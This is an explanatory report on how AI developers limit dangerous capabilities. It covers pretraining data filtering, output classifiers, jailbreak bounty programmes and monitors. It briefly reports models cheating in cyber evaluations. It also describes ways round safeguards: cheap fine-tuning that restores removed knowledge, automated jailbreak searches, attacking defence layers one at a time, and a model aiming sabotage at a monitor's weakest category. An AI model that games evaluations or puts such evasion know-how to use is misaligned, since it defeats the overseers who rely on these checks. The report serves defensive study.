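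305 million tokens is only about one 1,800th of each model's training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such fine-tuning run takes close to ten hours on a single H200 chip and costs about $50. They put the cost of undoing the protection at less than $100 for an attacker who already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They thought the real obstacle would be getting the data, because the WMDP tests and documents had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy.

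The researchers tested how well the models could use information in the prompt by writing 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and putting the relevant abstract before each question. The models trained on reduced data answered well. Circuit breaking largely prevented models from using the abstracts to answer, so the two methods complemented each other, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

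The researchers also tried adding documents with false information about biological threats, but this often raised the models' scores instead of lowering them. They suspect that even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the test.

Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that removing text affects a model's knowledge and its dispositions differently. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that has not read them is unlikely to produce it. Rudeness, or a willingness to help with a crime, requires no precise knowledge, and a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. If they are right, removing documents can make a model unable to provide certain dangerous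 facts, but developers still need refusal training to make it decline other harmful requests.

Their models were also small by current standards and had no training as chatbots, and a multiple-choice score is weak evidence that a model could help someone in a laboratory. A stronger attack than the ones they tried might have recovered more. A press release from the University of Oxford (2025) quotes Stephen Casper, one of the two lead researchers, as saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", but the experiment showed only that it learned slowly.

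### Anthropic's smaller effect

A week after *Deep Ignorance* appeared, Anthropic published its own experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. They scored documents with a small language model that they had trained in the same way as Anthropic's output classifiers. They drew extra documents from a larger pool so that the models trained on filtered and unfiltered data had equal numbers of examples.

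On the WMDP questions, the score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. As a share of the margin above guessing, the loss was

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Filtering caused no significant loss on general knowledge, ordinary science, code or prose. But the model trained on unfiltered data scored only 8.7 points above chance on weapons questions, so the test could not show how filtering would affect a model with extensive knowledge of weapons. Chen and colleagues did not try to restore the removed knowledge by fine-tuning, and left that for later work.

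The experiment also showed that a good classifier is hard to choose. A classifier's score on test documents was a poor guide to what the finished model would know, and each proper check required training another model. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on artificial documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, did best, with 0.96 on a scale that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. The small trained model scored 0.94. Sonnet needed too much computation to read the whole collection, so they tried it as a second step after the small model. The model they trained on the filtered collection did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained with no removal, probably because real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

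### Models of proteins and genomes

Some of the models that could help most with a biological weapon work with proteins rather than ordinary language. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model is trained to fill in missing letters. In the process it learns a good deal about which changes will keep a protein working. This is useful for designing drugs and vaccines, but it could also help someone alter a virus.

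Developers usually release the weights of biological AI models. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, only 1.4% of the biological models it counted, excluding large language models, had any safeguards, compared with 95% of the leading language models. Developers who do protect their biological models often do so by leaving dangerous data out of training. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants.

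In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson describe BioRiskEval, a set of tests that they and colleagues developed in 2025 to see how well data filtering works. The tests measure how well a model predicts viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and how dangerous a virus is to its host. The researchers found that fine-tuning could quickly restore some of the missing ability, and in some cases they did not need to change the model. Scale AI, a partner in the work, reports that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers, and that a linear probe, the simple tool Anthropic also uses to detect misuse, could extract some of it. A model can apparently learn something about the excluded viruses from data on the rest of biology.

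These results were hard to interpret because there was no second Evo 2 trained on all the data. Maiwald and colleagues point out, about another test of the same model, that nobody knew how well it would have done if no data had been removed, so nobody could tell how much of the lost ability had come back. Their own study, by researchers at UK AISI, Oxford and elsewhere, solved this by training one version with the data and one without it.

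The researchers trained models of a standard type, ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The widest removal took out all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8% of the collection. Narrower removals took out, for example, only the proteins of viruses that infect humans. One test correlated the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

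From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with full training data but by only 0.071 without the viral proteins, almost two thirds less. For other proteins it rose by about 0.23 in both cases. The effect of removal grew with model size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) had found the same in ordinary language models trained with individual tokens removed instead of whole documents.

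The damage was very uneven, though. In the largest models, most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the family that includes influenza, one of the more worrying groups of viruses, the correlation fell by 0.018, so the removal had almost no effect on the models' performance on this task.

The protection was also cheap to undo. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the viral proteins they had left out, until it matched the version trained on everything. The most expensive case, with the largest model, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost between $47 and $79. A standard rule estimates the computation for training a model as six times its parameters times its training tokens. Here that is

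6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3.15 × 10^11) ≈ 5.7 × 10^21 operations

and the recovery took at most 2.4 × 10^19, or less than half a percent of it.

Further training on permitted data also made the filtered model noticeably better at predictions for viruses. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, its predictions for viruses closed 63% of the gap to the full model's original performance on one set of measurements and 33% on another. The full model gained from the same training, so it stayed ahead.

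Recovery did become more expensive as the models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. From their second-largest model size to their largest, the number of parameters grew by a factor of 4.6 and the cost by a factor of about three to six. If cost stayed roughly proportional to size, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would take $5,000 to $8,000, which would discourage a casual user but not a well-funded group. This projection is rough because it extrapolates from two models to one a hundred times larger.

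The attacker in this study had a large advantage because the sequences of viral proteins are already public. The models learned about each family of viruses mostly from that family's own data, so Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data as well as to the models. This could work for measurements that laboratories have yet to make, but not for data that anyone can already download.

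### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The first prominent test on a leading open-weight model came from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as the company's most capable open-weight model. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. This ability was unintended and came from security material in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning.

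Moonshot removed both before releasing the weights, and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and asked it to write working attacks. A version trained with both left in solved 90.5% of these tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model solved 33%. The new training therefore added 57.5 percentage points, and the removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points.

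Allowing three attempts makes the effect look a little smaller than it was. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a success rate of 90.5% in three attempts would mean about 54% in one, and 81% would mean about 43%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so this is only an illustration. But an attacker can usually try three or more times, so the three-attempt rates are closer to the actual risk.

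Two things probably explain the modest result. Moonshot removed the data only from the later stages of training, and the new model seems to share its base with the previous one, Kimi K3, so it would have kept whatever that base had learned about security. Security is also harder to separate from other knowledge than virology is. To repair a flaw in a program, a model has to understand what makes it a flaw, and most of that understanding comes from ordinary programming. An obscure fact about a virus appears in few documents and has little other use.

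Moonshot said it did not want open weights to push the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also pointed out that open models help defenders, such as people who maintain old software that rarely gets a security review. These are serious arguments, but they would also apply to a model that still had the dangerous knowledge, provided it too was behind the leading models. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which few developers have done, but the test was its own and outsiders cannot repeat it.

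### Is removal worth the cost?

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, argued on X in 2026 that removing dangerous knowledge from training data was not the right defence against chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that if a model knew nothing dangerous, it would matter little whether someone jailbroke it or stole its weights. But Anthropic had found that removing only very specific material had little effect on what its models could do. Broader removal gave mixed results, and making it work would probably have meant taking out so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to scientists.

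Wei also objected that models increasingly do their own research with search tools, so what they remember matters less. Anthropic had tried to deal with this problem too, but had not gotten enough assurance. Wei thought Constitutional Classifiers gave strong protection and were much easier to adapt, whereas a change to the pretraining data takes effect only in the next model.

Kyle O'Brien, who led the training work for *Deep Ignorance*, replied that there was too little public evidence to settle the matter. Wei had not said how much useful science the models lost, how careful the scoring was, or whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In O'Brien's experience, such replacements prevented most of the damage to a model's knowledge of ordinary biology. It was also unclear which conclusions came from full experiments and which from smaller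 ones.

Anthropic's published study does not answer these questions, since it found no significant loss in ordinary science. The small effect it found on weapons knowledge fits Wei's account, as does Moonshot's result. *Deep Ignorance* is evidence against that account, because it reported scores near guessing on the removed knowledge and little loss elsewhere. Model size may explain the difference, since a larger model can work out more of what is missing. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models lose more from removal, but they compared each model with an equally large one trained on the full data. The risk of misuse depends on a model's absolute ability, and the models trained without viral data still got better at viruses as they grew, though more slowly.

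O'Brien also proposed a way to avoid the loss to science. A developer could train one model on the reduced data for more than 99% of users, then continue training a copy on the removed documents for registered biologists. This would be practical because a model can learn a missing subject quickly. But that also makes removal a weak defense for open-weight models, since an attacker can do the extra training. The plan suits companies that keep their weights private. These companies can also use classifiers, so their choice depends on cost and how well each method works.

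Developers of open-weight models don't have that choice, as O'Brien stressed, because users can remove classifiers and refusals once the weights are released. Wei's argument was about Anthropic's closed models, so Wei and O'Brien disagree less than they seem to. Removing dangerous knowledge can be not worthwhile for Claude and still be the best available protection for a model that anyone can download.

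By the autumn of 2026 O'Brien had become more pessimistic about that case too. O'Brien (2026) wrote in a forum post that removal alone is insufficient for open-weight models, and worried that *Deep Ignorance* had given a "too rosy" picture. The paper had played down the danger of models with search tools, because a person with a search tool could read the same material without the model. That reasoning made sense for the chatbots of 2025, but it makes much less sense for agents that can run experiments around the clock for someone who already knows how to do them.

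Coding agents also make fine-tuning easier for people who lack the skill. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* discusses how language models can help users strip the safeguards from open biological models, and concludes that leaving dangerous knowledge out of training tends to slow or deter attackers but does not block them. The cost estimates of $50 to $80 exclude the attacker's time and expertise, which used to be a large part of what fine-tuning required.

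O'Brien worried mainly that people would see Moonshot's approach of removing dangerous knowledge as a solution. Readers of headlines such as AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) could easily miss how small the reduction in danger was. No one has a reliable way to stop a model from learning a dangerous subject later, or from reasoning about it when someone supplies the material, and O'Brien wants developers of open models to invest in such methods.

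Some researchers are instead trying to confine the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part before release. Like O'Brien's proposal, this produces one model for the public and one for trusted users, but it needs only one round of training. Researchers have tested it on models with up to 5 billion parameters.

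## Do AI filters face the antivirus race, and when does training hold up better?

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can combine filters, refusals and limits on what the model knows, and must decide how much to rely on each. The history of antivirus software can guide that choice only where the conditions are similar. Signatures failed because malware writers could test against them in private, disguise a program without weakening it, and make new files faster than antivirus companies could respond. AI developers have two advantages that antivirus companies mostly lacked: they control the model that produces the harmful text, and their detectors can classify text by its meaning.

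### Testing in private

Malware authors could privately test their files against the scanners they wanted to evade, often through a paid service. The Dutch police described one such service, AVCheck, as one of the most widely used in the world, according to INCIBE's *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*.

On 27 May 2025 American, Dutch and Finnish authorities took AVCheck offline. They also seized Crypt.guru, Cryptor.live and Cryptor.biz, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. In *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, says investigators made undercover purchases from the sites and linked the sites to known ransomware groups. The closures made malware testing less convenient, but criminals can still buy the scanners.

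Testing a hosted filter means sending prompts to its developer. The UK AI Security Institute's automated search for jailbreaks took about 660,000 queries, costing $330, to beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries, costing $210, to beat the classifier that checks prompts to GPT-5. The money is trivial, but the institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, so the number of queries would be a real obstacle for a criminal.

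Suppose a developer closes an account after 100 flagged prompts, and the classifier flags half of the 660,000 queries. The search would use up 3,300 accounts. Criminals can open accounts in bulk, but the developer can look for thousands of accounts sending similar prompts. The institute recommends this kind of monitoring across all traffic because it doubts that better classifiers alone would stop the search. The method also takes skill. It took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help.

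Attackers can avoid some of this exposure by practising on a substitute. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built an open-source version of the layered defences that large developers use and then attacked it. An attack they prepared without access to the target system succeeded on 33% of dangerous requests. A company that protects its product with a public guard model, such as Llama Guard, loses even more of its advantage over attackers, because they can download the same model and test against it in private, as they would with a virus scanner.

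### What disguise costs the attacker

A packed virus does the same damage as an unpacked one, but a language model that has to disguise its answers often gives worse ones. In Anthropic's tests, one disguise left Claude barely better than guessing on hard science questions. This substantially helps the defender, but attackers can reduce the loss in quality. The answers that the UK AI Security Institute first got past Constitutional Classifiers averaged 25.5% on a scale that checks for specific technical details. Basic changes to the prompts raised the average to 68%.

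Some harmful requests need no disguise. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 because of a bypass that Amazon's researchers had reported. According to The Decoder, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its bugs. Programmers make the same request every day, so the model answers as well as it can.

Attackers have the most trouble disguising harmful text in fields where it looks very different from harmless text. Instructions for making a nerve agent are hard to present as anything else, but a list of flaws in a program is equally useful to someone fixing them and someone exploiting them.

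### Signatures for prompts

Some companies have copied antivirus practice almost step by step. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe a platform at the technology company Cisco. Every night a program collects the previous day's research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports, and ranks each new threat by a score:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

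T is the priority of the attack technique, M is the priority of the models it affects, S is the credibility of the source and E is how easy the attack is to carry out. The result runs from 0 to 5. A technique with T = 5, M = 4 and E = 4 scores about 3.7 if S = 2 and about 4.7 if S = 5. Cisco gives research papers a low credibility score because some of the attacks in them are only theoretical.

For threats near the top of the list, an analyst writes a rule describing wording that recurs in an attack. The rule is in YARA, a language malware analysts use to describe patterns in files. Cisco tests the rule on every prompt in its database to find harmless ones the rule would block, then releases it to customers gradually. Swanda and colleagues cite the CrowdStrike outage as the kind of accident they want to avoid.

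Cisco's machine-learning detectors take days to weeks to update, because retraining can change how they classify prompts unrelated to the new attack. A new version first runs alongside the old one on real traffic without blocking anything. The YARA rule gives some protection in the meantime. Swanda and colleagues explain the process in detail but do not measure how many attacks it stops.

An earlier experiment, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), shows how much protection such rules are likely to give. It tested five ways of adapting a defence after seeing only one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, and the defences learned from those. The researchers then tested the defences against new attacks that used the same strategies and against altered versions of the strategies.

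The best defence was a guard model retrained on the imitations. It cut the success rate of the original strategies by a factor of more than 240 and that of the altered versions by a factor of more than 15. Text patterns, the closest equivalent to signatures, also worked well against the original strategies but lost much more of their effect against the altered ones. About 12% of attacks succeeded when the guard was retrained without the imitations, compared with about 1.3% when it was retrained on all 1,000.

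Peng and colleagues assumed the developer would notice a successful jailbreak soon after it happened. They point out that rapid response is a poor defence when a single answer can do great harm, because the developer reacts only after the answer has gone out. It works better against a crime that requires many answers over several weeks.

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used a similar method in a commercial product since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training conversations, half of them harmless. The system keeps every conversation that the current guard gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, adds some of the easier ones, and trains a new guard on these and the data from earlier rounds. This takes 16 to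 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did everything by hand. In its first two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on the other, an attack that used a less common language, because the models that write the training data perform poorly in such languages.

The results also show that training a guard on some threats does little to prepare it for others. Ming and colleagues trained the guard on six threats in turn and scored it on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines its detection rate with the share of its flags that are correct. On the sixth threat, a new form of disguise, it scored 58 at the start and only 69 after training on the other five. Training on the sixth raised the score to 97. The guard also scored 92 on a separate collection of attacks of that type, so each update covers far more than a signature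 would, but Sangfor still has to discover each type of attack before it can train the guard on it.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard that updates itself from public sources every week or month, without human involvement. It searches for new papers and datasets of jailbreaks, and uses a dataset's popularity as a rough sign of its quality. This takes few resources, but it cannot protect against jailbreaks that attackers keep secret. Someone might also weaken the guard by adding false examples to a popular dataset. Ming and colleagues kept the human confirmation step partly to make such poisoning difficult.

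None of these systems is as fast as Microsoft's antivirus servers, which produced a signature for the Spora ransomware in five seconds. Hosted filters are faster to deliver, because an update protects every user as soon as the developer installs it on its own servers. Testing can take much longer. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new classifier before the export controls ended, according to the Miami Herald. Negotiations probably accounted for much of that time, so the delay is a poor measure of how fast Anthropic can retrain a classifier.

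### Paying people to report jailbreaks

Software companies learn about many flaws from outsiders, often by paying a bounty for each report. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute supported similar programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Professional Security reports that the two bodies also suggested principles for running such programmes, based partly on the institute's experience judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

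Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that even the existing programmes work badly. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign agreements that forbid them to publish their findings without permission, even after the company has fixed the problem. It is also unclear whether they may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced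 instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade reports, alert every affected developer and allow publication after a fixed period. The CERT Coordination Center has done this for ordinary software since 1988. Both authors look for jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from better terms for reporting them. Still, Anthropic has shown that more open rules are possible by letting anyone report a cybersecurity jailbreak for Fable 5 without a secrecy agreement and tell other developers about it. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

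According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), Anthropic explicitly modelled its severity scale for jailbreaks on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which companies use to decide which software flaws to repair first.

A bounty provides less protection for a language model than for ordinary software. A good patch removes a software flaw completely, while a retrained classifier blocks the reported technique and only some of its variations. Google argues that jailbreaks don't suit disclosure programmes because they need long-term work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. The results from *Rapid Response* support them for the strategies it tested, but Sangfor's results suggest that the next class of jailbreaks will probably need its own reports.

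### Control over the model

AI developers train the model that would write the harmful text, so they can use some defences that have no antivirus equivalent. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, for example, training models to resist requests to disguise their output, which would leave fewer disguised outputs for the classifier to detect. The closest parallel in antivirus history is the work of operating-system companies, such as Microsoft's decision to turn off AutoRun for USB sticks.

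But changing the main model is slow and expensive, which Ming and colleagues give as a reason to put a separate guard model beside it. A guard model with 1.7 billion parameters can go through a full round of retraining in a day.

### Meaning, form and purpose

A classifier built from a language model responds to meaning as well as form, but it can still fail in two ways. It may not recognise a known danger in an unfamiliar form, which is roughly how polymorphic viruses got past scanners. It may also miss dangerous content in an ordinary form because nobody trained it to block that category.

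Ming and colleagues show that the second kind of failure can go unnoticed. They compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself when it detects unusual prompts. On two new categories of harmful content, AdaptiveGuard never retrained because the prompts looked normal. One category was misinformation about territorial sovereignty, which shows that what a classifier treats as harmful depends on who wrote its rules. Better language understanding would not be enough to identify which political claims a company wants to block.

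Unfamiliar forms can cause false alarms too. Before retraining, Sangfor's guard caught 97% of harmful prompts that used a new kind of role-play, but it also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. It caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling.

Even a classifier that correctly identifies what a user is requesting may be unable to detect why they want it. Anthropic therefore expects to keep blocking the riskier cybersecurity requests, even from professionals, until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust.

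### The arithmetic of layers

In Anthropic's test from January 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with its classifiers. Out of 1,000 attempts, 860 would get past the refusals and 44 would get past everything. The classifiers therefore let through about 5% of what reached them:

P(passes classifiers | passes model) = 0.044 / 0.86 ≈ 0.051

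The 5.1% figure may not hold for better-trained models, because it comes from attempts that only had to get past a weaker model's refusals. Attempts that get past a stronger model may be better disguised, so the classifiers may miss more of them. If better training cut the share of attempts that got past the refusals to 10%, the combined rate could therefore be higher than 0.10 × 0.051, or about 0.5%.

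Two layers can also have the same blind spot. Suppose each layer lets through 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. Now suppose that 5% of attacks use an unfamiliar form that neither layer recognises, and that the failures are independent for the other 95%. Each layer must then let through about 5.3% of those others to reach 10% overall, and the share that gets past both is

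0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

or more than five times as many, even though neither layer has become worse. Layers that work differently are less likely to have such a blind spot, which is why Anthropic's combination of a linear probe and a text classifier did better than two text classifiers.

An attacker who adapts causes a more serious problem. The 4.4% is an average over a fixed set of attempts, but a real attacker does not pick from that set at random. Someone who finds one of the 44 that work can reuse it, and it may then succeed almost every time.

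Attackers can also work on one layer at a time. Suppose the layers fail independently, with one random variation in 100 getting past the refusals and one in 1,000 getting past the classifiers. An attacker who needs a single variation to pass both will try about 100,000 on average. If the attacker can solve the two problems separately and combine the solutions, it takes about 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 tries. Multiplying the two rates works for random attempts, but the combined attempt was built to pass both layers.

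Experiments support this concern. McKenzie and colleagues built classifiers that reduced the success rate of existing attacks on their most dangerous requests to zero, but an attack designed to defeat the whole system layer by layer succeeded on 71% of them. The UK AI Security Institute likewise used a simple jailbreak against the model's refusals and its automated search against the classifier. A developer can make this harder by giving the same response whichever layer blocks a request, so that the attacker can't tell which one did. This doesn't help if the attacker can easily tell the layers apart in another way, for example because one responds faster.

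### A hosted chatbot and a narrow danger

Output classifiers are currently more robust than trained refusals when a chatbot runs on a company's own servers and the subject is one such as chemical weapons. Attackers have to test their attacks where the developer can see them, disguise tends to make the answers worse, and few ordinary users need the forbidden information. The UK AI Security Institute found it much easier to develop jailbreaks for the models' refusals than attacks on the classifiers.

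The strongest objection is that an automated search produced universal jailbreaks for a few hundred dollars each. Criminals who can't run such a search might buy the result from someone who can, just as malware authors bought crypting services. Monitoring helps because a jailbreak with many buyers leaves many traces, and the developer can retrain the classifier after finding them. A jailbreak that a small group keeps to itself is more dangerous.

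Refusals have also improved since Anthropic's 2025 test, so the difference between the layers may be shrinking. Protection still varies greatly between developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research in which one of them combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

### A model anyone can download

Users of an open-weight model can remove its filters and refusals, so the most robust protection is for the model to lack dangerous knowledge. But when the data are public, restoring that knowledge may cost less than $100, as it did for models of viral proteins. Removing knowledge is therefore a reasonable protection against casual misuse but a weak one against a laboratory with its own data. If even a short delay before users restore some ability would be unacceptable, the developer's only dependable option is not to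 release the weights.

### Harm in small pieces

Neither refusals nor an exchange classifier can do much about a harmful project that someone divides into harmless requests. Sangfor's guard has the same limitation, since it checks only single requests and single exchanges.

Monitoring across conversations is the better protection because weak evidence adds up. Suppose a detector flags 1% of an ordinary user's requests and 10% of an attacker's as slightly suspicious. One flag means very little, but if the flags are independent, an attacker has about a 94% chance of at least six after 100 requests, compared with about 0.05% for an ordinary user. The security company Group-IB recommends this kind of monitoring for agents as well.

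The objection is that a user's requests are not independent. A security researcher may work on suspicious subjects all day and look just like an attacker after 100 requests. Even if only 0.05% of innocent users were flagged, a service with a million users would flag about 500 of them. An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts or companies. Removing information from the training data avoids some of these difficulties if the attacker's project depends on a rare fact, since the model can't supply that fact even in pieces, but it helps much less with hacking.

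### Agents that act

An agent can do harm with a command or a file upload even when everything it writes to the user looks harmless. Group-IB states that content filters never detect an unauthorised call to another program. That is true of a filter that reads only the final answer, but a developer can have a classifier check each action before the agent carries it out. Judging an action is harder than intercepting it, because the same action may be right in one task and wrong in another.

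Limits on what an agent can do are therefore the most robust protection. An agent that repairs code but has no permission to publish it cannot send malicious code to an outside project, whether a user told it to or it decided to on its own. Like Microsoft's block on macros, this limit works even if nobody recognises the attack.

However, a useful agent needs some dangerous permissions. If a company wants its agent to publish code, only a monitor or the model's own disposition can prevent it from publishing something harmful. The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 in simulated attacks suggests that training may make a large difference here. But developers cannot yet count on a model's disposition to hold under pressure, and UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. It makes sense to remove the permissions an agent never needs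 and rely on training and monitoring for the rest.

### A model that works against its developer

If a model is untrustworthy, an external monitor is more robust than trained refusals because it can still work when the model does not cooperate. Unlike a malware author, the model usually cannot test the monitor in private, and one failed attempt may be enough for the developer to investigate it and shut it down. It also helps if the model lacks relevant knowledge.

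The main objection is that nobody knows how well such monitors work against a model that chooses when to attack. In November 2026 AISI published a case study on how the choice of attack strategy in a test can make a monitor look more reliable than it is. For example, suppose a monitor catches 99% of attempts at each of nine kinds of sabotage, but only 59% of attempts at a tenth. In a test with equal numbers of all ten kinds, it catches 95% overall, but a model that knows this weakness and attempts only the tenth kind will escape 41% of the time.

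If the AI's plan required five such attempts and the monitor's mistakes were independent, all five would go undetected only about 1% of the time. A plan that needed one attempt would still have a 41% chance of going undetected, so a developer also has to make sure that no single action can do irreversible damage.
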